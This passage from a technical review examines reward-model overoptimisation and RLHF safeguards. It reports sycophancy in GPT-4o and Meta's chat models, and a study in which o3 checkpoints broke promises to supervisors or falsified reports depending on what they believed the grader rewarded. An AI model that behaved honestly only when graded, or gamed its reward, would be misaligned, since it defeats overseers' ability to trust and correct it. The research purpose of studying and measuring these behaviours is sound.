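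OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions. Two days after the release, it could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs ratings came from real people, so this case is evidence against the idea that fresh human feedback will prevent drift. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at the time. A user who is told that a reckless business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and regret the plan six months later, after the click has entered the training data. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The A/B tests could not catch this problem either, because they also measured short-term reactions.

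*CharacterFlywheel* describes related problems with Meta's chat models. Users often clicked thumbs-up when saying thanks or good night at the end of a conversation, so a model trained to predict clicks learned to favour flattery. They also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer and not to the clarifying questions before it, so the model learned to prefer wordy answers to useful questions. Meta decided not to use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, and used them only as an extra score when choosing examples to imitate.

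The GPT-4o update shows that fresh human input, which anchors a training loop, can pull a model in the wrong direction. Because it was a single release with such input, it was not a closed loop and is not evidence that errors compound over rounds. Reinforcement learning needs scores for new answers that no user has seen, so a model presumably predicted users' clicks, but OpenAI doesn't describe that model. OpenAI also hasn't published the weights of the signals, the A/B test results or a measurement of how much more sycophantic GPT-4o became. It did commit to treating behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to adding sycophancy tests.

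### Meta's fifteen versions

*CharacterFlywheel* gives a much fuller record of an anchored loop. Meta built 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it, the last in March 2025. Human annotators compared new answers throughout, and Meta retrained its reward models on the growing set of comparisons.

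Four successive reward models, trained between September and December 2024, became more accurate on the full set of comparisons. Accuracy rose from 0.652 to 0.746 on static comparisons, in which annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation, and from 0.573 to 0.650 on interactive comparisons, which annotators made while chatting. Most of the static gain came from newer conversations, since accuracy on the September comparisons rose only from 0.725 to 0.742.

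The scores also look low partly because people disagree. In a separate test, three annotators judged each pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair agreed with a random annotator 60.2% of the time, up from 59.0% before this training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. A developer who tested only against single labels might have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

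Each version after launch went through a week-long A/B test. *Breadth* measures how regularly users engaged with the product, and *depth* measures how much they used it when they did. The table shows the change in each (%). It also shows how often the reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's (%), first on user prompts and then on prompts from Meta's internal testing.

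| Version | Reward-model wins, user prompts | Reward-model wins, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.38 | +3.5 |
| 9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.73 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.09 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.47 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.12 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.41 | +5.0 |

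Meta counts seven of the eight as improvements on both measures, but by these figures only six rose on both, and some of the changes are within the margin of error. Preference training was also not responsible for all of the gains. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate comparison, about as much as the whole version did.

Version 12 is a clear case of overoptimisation. It had the highest win rate of any version on user prompts, but it lost to its predecessor on internal prompts, and depth fell. Meta concluded that it had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable and decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

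The evidence for that exact limit is weak. *CharacterFlywheel* describes versions 13 to 15 as staying within it, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above the limit and did well. Win rates on the internal prompts look more informative. The three versions with the lowest internal win rates (8, 12 and 15) also had the three smallest changes in breadth. With only eight versions, this could be luck, but a policy that wins on one set of prompts and loses on another is suspicious wherever the limit is set.

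Meta also tried to curb emoji use by removing all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes the increase to earlier turns of the conversation, whose style the policy tends to copy. Hitchhiking might also have contributed. If warm answers score well and tend to contain emojis, selection will favour emojis even though they are removed before scoring.

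The episode partly supports anchoring. Fresh human labels did not prevent overoptimisation within a cycle, but the damage did not build up, and depth rose by 19.4% in the next version. The recovery may have had other causes, because Meta had also changed its annotation guidelines, data and optimisation limits, and there was no parallel version without the new labels for comparison.

Engagement can also rise without answers getting better. A character that kept people talking by making them lonely would do well on both of Meta's measures, so the published results cannot rule out drift towards conversations that users would not want on reflection. Meta does not say how many comparisons its annotators made for each version, and it reports engagement only as percentage changes.

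### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model can learn to mention goblins often or to flatter users without any representation of the process that scores it, and it then keeps doing so whether or not anyone is grading. A *reward-seeking* model, by contrast, has some representation of what its grader rewards, and its behaviour changes when that representation changes.

The two are hard to tell apart by looking at ordinary answers, because both score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards task completion and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards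 honesty and a leadership that wants task completion. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so there was no behaviour to imitate.

For a behaviour such as finishing the task by breaking a promise, their measure is a difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

Here p_G is how often the model shows the behaviour when the documents say that the grader favours it and the developer opposes it, and p_D is how often it does so when the roles are reversed. The value is near zero if the behaviour is purely a habit. The documents give the grader and developer opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

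The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

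The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to deceive. It became honest when it learned from them that the grader valued honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended largely on the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, four versions of o3 sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the others. Results from two outside models, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, supported the method. On one style choice,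 the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Anthropic's models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than a passing mention of graders because it suggests the representation helped the model score well.

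The o3 result comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks. The blogger vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It may not have become a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could also mean the method was poorly set up. They needed many attempts to make the documents work reliably.

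One explanation for the trend in o3 is that knowing what graders want is useful in many tasks. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the environments were diverse enough.

A small calculation shows why a variety of training environments could matter. Suppose each environment has its own trick for scoring well, which starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and both earn the same reward. If training raises the log-odds of a useful strategy by 8 in total, grader reasoning gains all 8 because it works in every environment. With two environments, each local trick gains 4 and is still about 18 times as common as grader reasoning. With ten, each gains only 0.8, and grader reasoning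 overtakes it. This assumes that local tricks stay local, which the goblins did not, and a trick that transfers well would also benefit from variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which should make arguments like this easier to test.

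The o3 run resembles a closed loop in that automatic graders, not people, scored the answers at each step. But it concentrated on capabilities, and its graders probably checked outcomes such as passing tests more often than they predicted human preferences. OpenAI has not published the full mix of tasks and graders, and users never received these versions of o3. The experiment therefore doesn't show a reward model's errors growing from round to round. Such errors, if they exist, would matter more with a reward-seeking policy, because it could infer what the reward model overrates and write it deliberately. A policy that doesn't model its grader can find overrated answers only by happening to sample them. Nobody has yet run the same test on a policy trained for many rounds against a preference reward model.

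## Which safeguards work without new human labels?

Developers can slow a policy's exploitation of a reward model without new human labels. The oldest method is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, either with a KL penalty or by stopping training early.

### Limits on movement

If a reward model overrates an answer by δ points, the formula for the ideal policy given earlier makes that answer e^{δ/β} times as common, relative to correctly scored answers, as it would be with accurate scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the true value lost by training on a proxy score, and describes the loss as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The factor e^{δ/β} does grow exponentially, but the loss levels off once overrated answers dominate, because it cannot exceed the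 range of true values.

The same mathematics offers a way to choose β before training. Draw answers from the starting policy and weight each one by e^{r/β}. The weighted average of their true values estimates the true value that ideal training would reach:

$$\hat v(\beta) = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}}$$

Repeating the sum for several values of β shows where true value would peak. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this approach to predict average reward, they typically needed fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt. Weaker penalties require more answers, because a few high-scoring ones then carry nearly all the weight. But the true value of each answer, v, has to come from a person or some other outside judge.

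A KL limit also restricts good and bad changes alike. Baldo and colleagues saw an "Okay" habit in about 60% of counselling replies. If the habit had started at 1% and nothing else had changed, its spread would have added only 2.1 nats of KL divergence, about the same as picking the best of 21 answers. A limit tight enough to block the habit would also block that much useful selection. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the related point that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward.

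Stopping training early avoids the worst of the damage, but choosing when to stop requires an outside measure, such as the benchmarks Baldo and colleagues used.

Like restarting the policy, keeping the original reference policy in every round removes the need to find the peak but can give up useful improvement, as in the earlier length example. It may also cause problems in later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training makes reward hacking worse when a reasoning model then trains online.

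### Merging models from several rounds

In May 2026, Fu and Xue proposed a compromise between a fixed reference policy and one that moves every round. Their method, TPMM-DPO, averages the parameters of the policies from different rounds and uses the merged model as the next reference:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\theta_t, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

The method learns the weights α by making the merged model favour the winning answers in the preference pairs. It also gives a bonus for spreading the weight over several models. Without the bonus, the weights tended to collapse onto one model, and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

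The 68.4% result comes from the third round of the experiment described earlier, in which a simulated rater labelled the later rounds and 10% of the labels were flipped at random. Ordinary repeated DPO reached 59.7%, and a plain average of the models reached 63.7%. Merging helped almost as much when no labels were flipped (70.8% with merging, 63.9% without it), so most of its benefit seems unrelated to noisy labels. With half the labels flipped, merging and ordinary repeated DPO performed about equally, and with 70% flipped, the merged model still ended below the starting model.

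Fu and Xue do not report a run that kept the original reference policy, so some of the gain may come from staying closer to the starting model, which does not require merging.

They also tested only random errors, and a consistent bias would behave differently. In the earlier example where answers kept getting longer, mean length rose by 1 every round. Suppose the next reference instead has the average length of all the models so far, with equal weights. Mean length after k rounds is then

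$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$$

The answers take 83 rounds instead of five to fall back to their starting quality. This is a large delay, but the policy never stops moving in the same direction. Learned weights could shorten the delay because they depend on the same biased labels and would tend to favour the models that had moved furthest.

### Ensembles and worst-case scoring

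An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, on the theory that an answer that exploits one will not exploit the others. The policy can train on the mean score or, in worst-case scoring, on the lowest. In this invented example, three reward models score three answers.

| Answer | True value | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 6 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
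| Padded with headings | 3 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident and wrong | 3 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Only Model 1 overrates headings, but its error is large enough to raise the padded answer's mean score above the correct answer's. *Pessimism's Paradox* describes policies finding such answers, which only some of an ensemble's models overrate. Worst-case scoring ranks the padded answer last. The confident answer scores highest under both rules, and the models' scores for it vary no more than their scores for the correct answer.

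Worst-case scoring has a cost, since one model that underrates a good answer can veto it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules are versions of a single formula:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Here the average is over the reward models, and β is the KL penalty. As β grows, the formula approaches the mean score, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the third common rule, a penalty for disagreement. At β = 10, the padded answer scores 5.6 and the correct one 6.0, so even mild caution reverses their order, but the confident answer still scores 8.0.

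By 2024, Coste and colleagues had shown that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found that some failures remained exploitable because every model in the ensemble shared them. Reward models differed more usefully when they were built from separately pretrained models than when only the fine-tuning varied.

Work from 2026 puts numbers on this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a group of J judges is worth when their errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ:

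$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

One study found that four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and at that level even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate may be too pessimistic because the study measured errors against another reward model's scores. It proves that noise in such reference scores cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the models being tested.

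They also tested selection on 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct for about 37% of the problems. Selecting by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and selecting by the lowest score gave one 10.8% of the time. The difference is well within the margin of error. Using five models together beat using a single model by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Wolf and colleagues saw a larger benefit from both rules, but with new simulated labels in every round.

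Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy's true value approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward model. The remaining gap shrinks like 1/√n for n models. If the average is unbiased, the policy ends up as good as one trained on the true values. But if the average overrates confident answers, adding more models won't stop the policy from overproducing them. They did not test this part of their theory with experiments.

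### Finding exploits first

REFORM tries to find answers that a reward model misjudges before the policy does. In the first version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe the search:

1. Train one policy on human preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The first should write answers of the preferred kind and the second answers of the rejected kind.
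2. Take the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, since earlier work suggests that these influence it most.
3. Write a new answer to each prompt, one token at a time. The first policy proposes its five likeliest next tokens, and the search picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text readable. With the second policy, the search raises the score instead.
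4. Keep a "preferred" answer if it scores below the original rejected one, and a "rejected" answer if it scores above the original preferred one.
5. Add these answers to the training data with the order corrected, and train a new reward model from scratch.

An answer is therefore classed as preferred or dispreferred according to the policy that wrote it, and it counts as misjudged if the reward model's score conflicts with that class. In one published example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The search produced a rambling, misspelt refusal, which was classed as preferred because of its policy. The reward model scored it below a suggestion that might cause an allergic reaction. Gemini and GPT-4 checked whether such answers belonged to their class, but only to evaluate the method, not to filter the training data.

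The additions made the dataset only 10% larger. According to the version Pathmanathan and Huang presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, robustness improved by 35–45% on average. The original tests measured how much accuracy fell when another language model made answers wordier or repeated, misspelt or capitalised harmful words. REFORM helped on average, though not with capitals. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs dropped slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Retraining from scratch was important, because fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs cut accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing.

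REFORM adds no new information about what people prefer. Its policies and reward model learned from the same human labels, and the method looks for places where they contradict each other. If the original raters favoured confident answers, the first policy will write confidently and the reward model will score the result highly, so the search finds nothing to correct. Pathmanathan and Huang also allow a variant that needs less compute because it steers an existing model with the reward model instead of training a separate policy, but this makes shared errors even more likely. They suggest that developers could have people label the answers the search finds, which would bring in outside judgement.

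### Evolving penalties

Dynalize, which Baldo and colleagues published in October 2026, waits for the policy to find an exploit and then penalises it. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for flaws in the high-scoring ones. It can add one penalty at a time, with evidence from answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

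$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where B_t is the list at step t and h_j is 1 if the answer shows flaw j and 0 otherwise. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled answer triggers it.

The penalties prevented most of the decline described earlier. At the end of training, the counselling policy trained with penalties scored 3.80 on MindEval, compared with 3.37 for the policy trained on the reward model alone. For fiction, the scores were 60.5 and 54.8. Both final scores with penalties were higher than the best scores the policies without them reached at any point, so stopping those policies' training early would not have done as well. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could bias the scores towards its own criteria, but the advantage in counselling was similar or larger when two other language models were the judges.

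Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 pairs in which a high-scoring answer without any listed flaw beat an answer that had one, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model's test accuracy was almost unchanged (78.6%, up from 78.5%). A policy trained against it still improved on MindEval and then declined, mostly because it developed new bad habits. REFORM may have the same problem, because its tests used a few preset kinds of change and did not follow a long training run to see what new bad habits a policy would develop.

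Unlike REFORM, Dynalize uses outside judgement. GLM 5.2 determines what counts as a flaw, and the researchers' instructions suggest looking for problems such as padding, stacked questions and formulaic openings. These judgements can be wrong. For example, Dynalize penalises counsellors for spending three or more sentences restating what the client said, and for prefacing an observation with a disclaimer. If psychologists sometimes prefer such replies for good reasons, the penalties override their expertise. Dynalize also cannot catch a flaw that GLM 5.2 classifies as good counselling, or one too rare to appear in its samples.

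### Errors that every component shares

The confident answer in the ensemble example got through because nothing in the scores marked it as wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is unavoidable. Apart from a constant for each prompt, model j's score is the true quality q plus an error e_j. Take any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero. Then

$$r_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

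The scores and the disagreements between models are the same whether the true quality is q or q + h, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases.

The proof covers ensembles, but the same reasoning applies to REFORM if its policies share the reward model's error, and to a merged model if every round's labels contain that error. Disagreement still helps decide which answers people should label, but it won't reveal a shared mistake. KL limits reduce an error's harm without having to detect it, so they restrain shared biases as well as individual ones, though they also restrain improvement.

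Greater consistency could explain the small accuracy gain from SAVE, the self-labelling method described earlier. Consistency does not help where a model is consistently wrong, so the gain does not show that SAVE can correct such errors.

Rule-checked rewards are a harder test of the claim. A program can mark a mathematics answer wrong even if every reward model scores it highly, and no person has to read the answer. Baldo and colleagues note that such rewards allow much longer training than preference reward models do. But the answer key is still an outside judgement that someone supplied in advance, even though the program can apply it to any number of new answers. The check also misses some errors. A faulty derivation earns full marks if it reaches the right number, as does faulty code if it passes an incomplete set of tests. A proof checker catches faulty derivations, but someone still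 has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended question.

Another language model is the obvious choice to judge answers to open-ended tasks, but it is hard to know which model to trust. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, both of which they had kept out of their ensembles. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one judge scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other.

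Even with an answer key, measuring a shared error precisely takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab devised a test that puts an upper limit on how much an ensemble's error varies between answers to the same prompt. On 80 mathematics problems, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance was typically about 0.017, so the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

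## How many human labels are needed, and on which samples?

The number of human labels needed depends on their purpose, and labels collected for one purpose often work poorly for another. Training a reward model from scratch has usually taken tens of thousands of comparisons. Correcting it after the policy has changed can take under a thousand, if the right answers are chosen for labeling. Auditing it, which means measuring how often it still agrees with people, takes about a thousand labels per round, regardless of model size.

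### Training with a tenth of the labels

Earlier methods of choosing which answers to compare had cut the number of labels by a factor of two to five. In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a factor of ten in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with 200,000 prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. A simulated rater labelled the answers in place of people during the experiment. It was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The rater estimated the probability that one answer would beat the other, and a random draw with that probability decided the label, so the same pair could get different labels, as it can from people.

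The comparison method was offline. It collected every label on the starting policy's answers, trained a reward model on them and then trained the policy. The new method updates both models after every 64 labels:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the system finds the pair of answers whose outcome it is least sure about, and the simulated rater labels that pair.
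3. The reward model trains on the 64 new labels.
4. The policy trains on pairs of answers that the updated reward model has scored.

To find uncertain pairs, Asghari and colleagues gave the reward model 100 extra output layers, or heads, which add less than 5% to its parameters. Each head starts from different random weights, so the heads' predictions differ where the labels so far leave the preference uncertain. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and the system picks the pair for which the heads' predicted probabilities vary most.

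Variance measures how much the heads disagree, not how evenly matched the two answers are. If all 100 heads give an answer a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, and another label would improve the reward model little. If half the heads give it 90% and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label is evidence against one half. In a published example where the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

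With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At a minute per comparison, 20,000 labels would take one person about 42 eight-hour days. Small batches also make human raters more practical than the 2,000 pauses calculated earlier would suggest, because the run needs only about 310 batches and 64 people working at once could label each one in about a minute.

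The same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the results, so the tenfold saving applies to learning that rater's preferences. Learning the preferences of a crowd of people with different standards might take more labels.

### Why earlier online methods collapsed

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an older checkpoint avoided it, but both gave a weaker policy. Their own solution was to add a small positive constant, ε, to the training signal:

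$$\Delta\theta = \big(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \text{penalty}$$

Here p is the reward model's probability that answer y beats the other answer in the pair. The penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent parameters. Without ε, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of +0.2 and the other answer gets −0.2. If ε were 0.05, the pushes would be +0.25 and −0.15.

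The paper doesn't explain why this works. One possible reason is that each token in the policy's answers is drawn from only the five most likely at that step. Lowering the probability of the losing answers as strongly as raising that of the winning ones could shift probability to other tokens, which never appear in the samples and so are never scored. The constant makes every sampled answer slightly more likely, which would counteract this shift.

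Even with this method, the reward model does most of the labelling. In the online version that Asghari and colleagues describe in most detail, the policy trains on the 64 labelled prompts and 64 unlabelled ones. Each prompt supplies four training pairs, counting both orders of the same two answers. On a labelled prompt, two of these come from the pair that the rater judged, and two from the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers. On an unlabelled prompt, the reward model's scores determine all four. Those scores alone therefore determine six of every eight pairs. They also set the direction and size of the update for all eight, because the rater's labels train only the reward model. When the researchers trained the policy directly on the labels, the results were not competitive.

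### The projected 1,000-fold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels used in this way would match a billion offline labels. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate after n labels,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

with separate values of a and b for each method, and extended both curves.

The tenfold saving at 20,000 online labels was measured, but the 1,000-fold saving at a million is a guess far outside the data, and it depends heavily on the exponents of the two curves. Setting the curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed grows as the number of online labels raised to the power b_online/b_offline. For 20,000 online labels to match 200,000 offline labels and a million to match a billion, this ratio must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million online labels would be about 230-fold. The offline curve would also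 have to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the measured comparison. Both curves approach a 100% win rate, so the formula assumes that neither method levels off below that.

### Asking the rater only about disputed prompts

Another way to save labels is to skip the rater on prompts where the reward model seems sure. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tested this with a reward model that had 20 heads. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each head picks its favourite. If p_j is the share of heads that pick answer j, the disagreement on prompt x is

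$$VE(x) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Disagreement is zero if every head picks the same answer and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. In each batch of 128 prompts, an automatic rule finds the cut-off that best separates high disagreement from low. Prompts above the cut-off go to the rater. For the rest, the system takes the pair of answers that the heads are most confident about and labels it with their average prediction. The first eight batches all go to the rater because the heads start out random.

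The simulated rater this time was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that always labels a given pair the same way. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for Llama 3 8B. SEA is an earlier method that also searches for uncertain pairs but does not use disagreement to decide which prompts to send to the rater.

| Method | Labels from the simulated rater | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
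| Starting model | 0 | 29.71 |
| Online DPO | 38,400 | 40.47 |
| SEA | 27,300 | 44.36 |
| AERO | 18,300 | 44.39 |

AERO beat online DPO with less than half the labels. It used a third fewer labels than SEA, but its answers were no better. Each score comes from one training run. AERO's advantage over online DPO did not appear on Arena-Hard, where the style-corrected scores were 17.2 for AERO, 17.7 for online DPO and 17.0 for the starting model, all within the margin of error.

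AERO's advantage depends partly on which prompts the rater sees, not only on using fewer rater labels and more of the reward model's own. Singhal and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by comparing AERO with a method that sent the same share of prompts to the rater but chose them at random. Over three runs, AERO had a higher average win rate at every number of labels. Its automatic cut-off may still send the rater too many prompts. In a single run, sending only the most disputed 15% of prompts gave a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 labels, compared with 63.8–64.6% for AERO with about 27,000.

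The reward model's own labels train the policy but never the reward model. Training a reward model on its own labels makes it more confident whether or not it is right, as the earlier self-labelling example showed. In AERO, it could also disable the routing. If the heads trained on their own combined labels, their predictions would converge, measured disagreement would fall, and fewer prompts would reach the rater.

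Singhal and colleagues also compared 6,381 labels from the reward model with the simulated rater's verdicts, and 76.4% matched. Nearly a quarter were therefore wrong by that standard, even though these were the pairs that the heads were surest about. The reward model labeled about 55% of the policy's training pairs in the main experiment with this model. If the error rate was the same there, about 13% of all the pairs had labels that contradicted the rater. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, because the rater picks a winner even when two answers are almost equally good.

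### Correcting a habit that the policy has picked up

A reward model that overrates one habit doesn't need 20,000 new labels. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much a single comparison reveals about a reward model's weights. For one feature it reduces to

$$I = p\,(1-p)\,(f_1 - f_2)^2$$

where p is the chance that the first answer wins, and f₁ and f₂ are the values of the feature in the two answers. As in the earlier discussion of coverage, only pairs that differ in the habit reveal anything about it. After n comparisons, the standard error of the weight is one over the square root of their total information.

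The counselling policy came to start 60% of its replies with "Okay". A developer might want to estimate how much people like or dislike this opening to within 0.2 points of score, which is enough to move a preference from 50% to 55%. If the replies are otherwise evenly matched, this takes about 380 pairs in which only one reply starts with "Okay". The number of labels needed to get that many pairs depends on where the pairs come from.

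| Source of the pairs | Pairs that differ in the habit | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| An early policy that has the habit in 1% of replies | 2% | 19,400 |
| The current policy, chosen at random | 48% | 800 |
| The current policy, always one reply with the habit and one without | 100% | 380 |

A label on the policy's latest answers is therefore about 24 times as useful here as a label on its early ones. Real replies differ in many other ways, which would raise all three numbers, but the ratios should be roughly similar. Choosing the pairs deliberately saves even more labels, but only if someone already knows about the habit. Random pairs from the current policy can also reveal other habits.

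The formula can also mislead a developer, because in practice p is the reward model's own estimate. The formula assigns a comparison with p = 0.95 only a fifth as much information as one with p = 0.5, so a system that maximises information will avoid it. But if the reward model is confidently wrong about that comparison, a human label for it would be one of the most useful available.

### How large should an audit be?

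In an audit, people compare pairs of answers from the current policy, and the developer counts how often the reward model picks the same winner. If the true agreement rate is q, the 95% margin of error for n random pairs is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

Estimating an agreement rate of 72% to within 3 points takes about 860 labels, or 14 hours of work at a minute each.

Detecting a change takes more, because both measurements have errors. To detect a fall from q₁ to q₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing it if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each round needs

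$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)\big]}{(q_1 - q_2)^2}$$

An audit needs about 1,330 labels per round to detect a fall from 72% to 67%, and about 8,100 to detect a fall from 72% to 70%. Ten rounds of the smaller audit would take 13,300 labels, two thirds of what Asghari and colleagues needed to train their policy. Audits therefore make up a large share of the total labels once training needs few of them.

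The pairs that humans label have to come from the current policy, because the reward model can still agree with humans on older answers while the policy moves to answers that the reward model misjudges. At least some of the pairs must also be chosen at random. Suppose the policy produces 10,000 pairs, and in 500 of them the reward model confidently picks the wrong answer because all its heads overrate polished prose. Labeling the 1,000 pairs on which the heads disagree most may find none of these errors, while a random 1,000 would contain about 50. Ensembles also miss mistakes that all their members share, and AERO's confident but wrong labels suggest that this problem is not rare.

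A developer can still favour disputed pairs, as long as every pair has a known chance of selection above zero. If disputed pairs have a 50% chance and the rest 5%, each label from a disputed pair gets a weight of 2 in the average and each of the others gets a weight of 20. The developer can later add the audit labels to the reward model's training data, where Wolf and colleagues found that keeping old comparisons helps. The developer can't then use those labels to test the reward model trained on them, so the next audit needs new ones.

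### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

An AI judge can label 20,000 pairs cheaply, but if it is biased, a larger sample only gives a more precise wrong answer. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human sample to measure the bias and subtract it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

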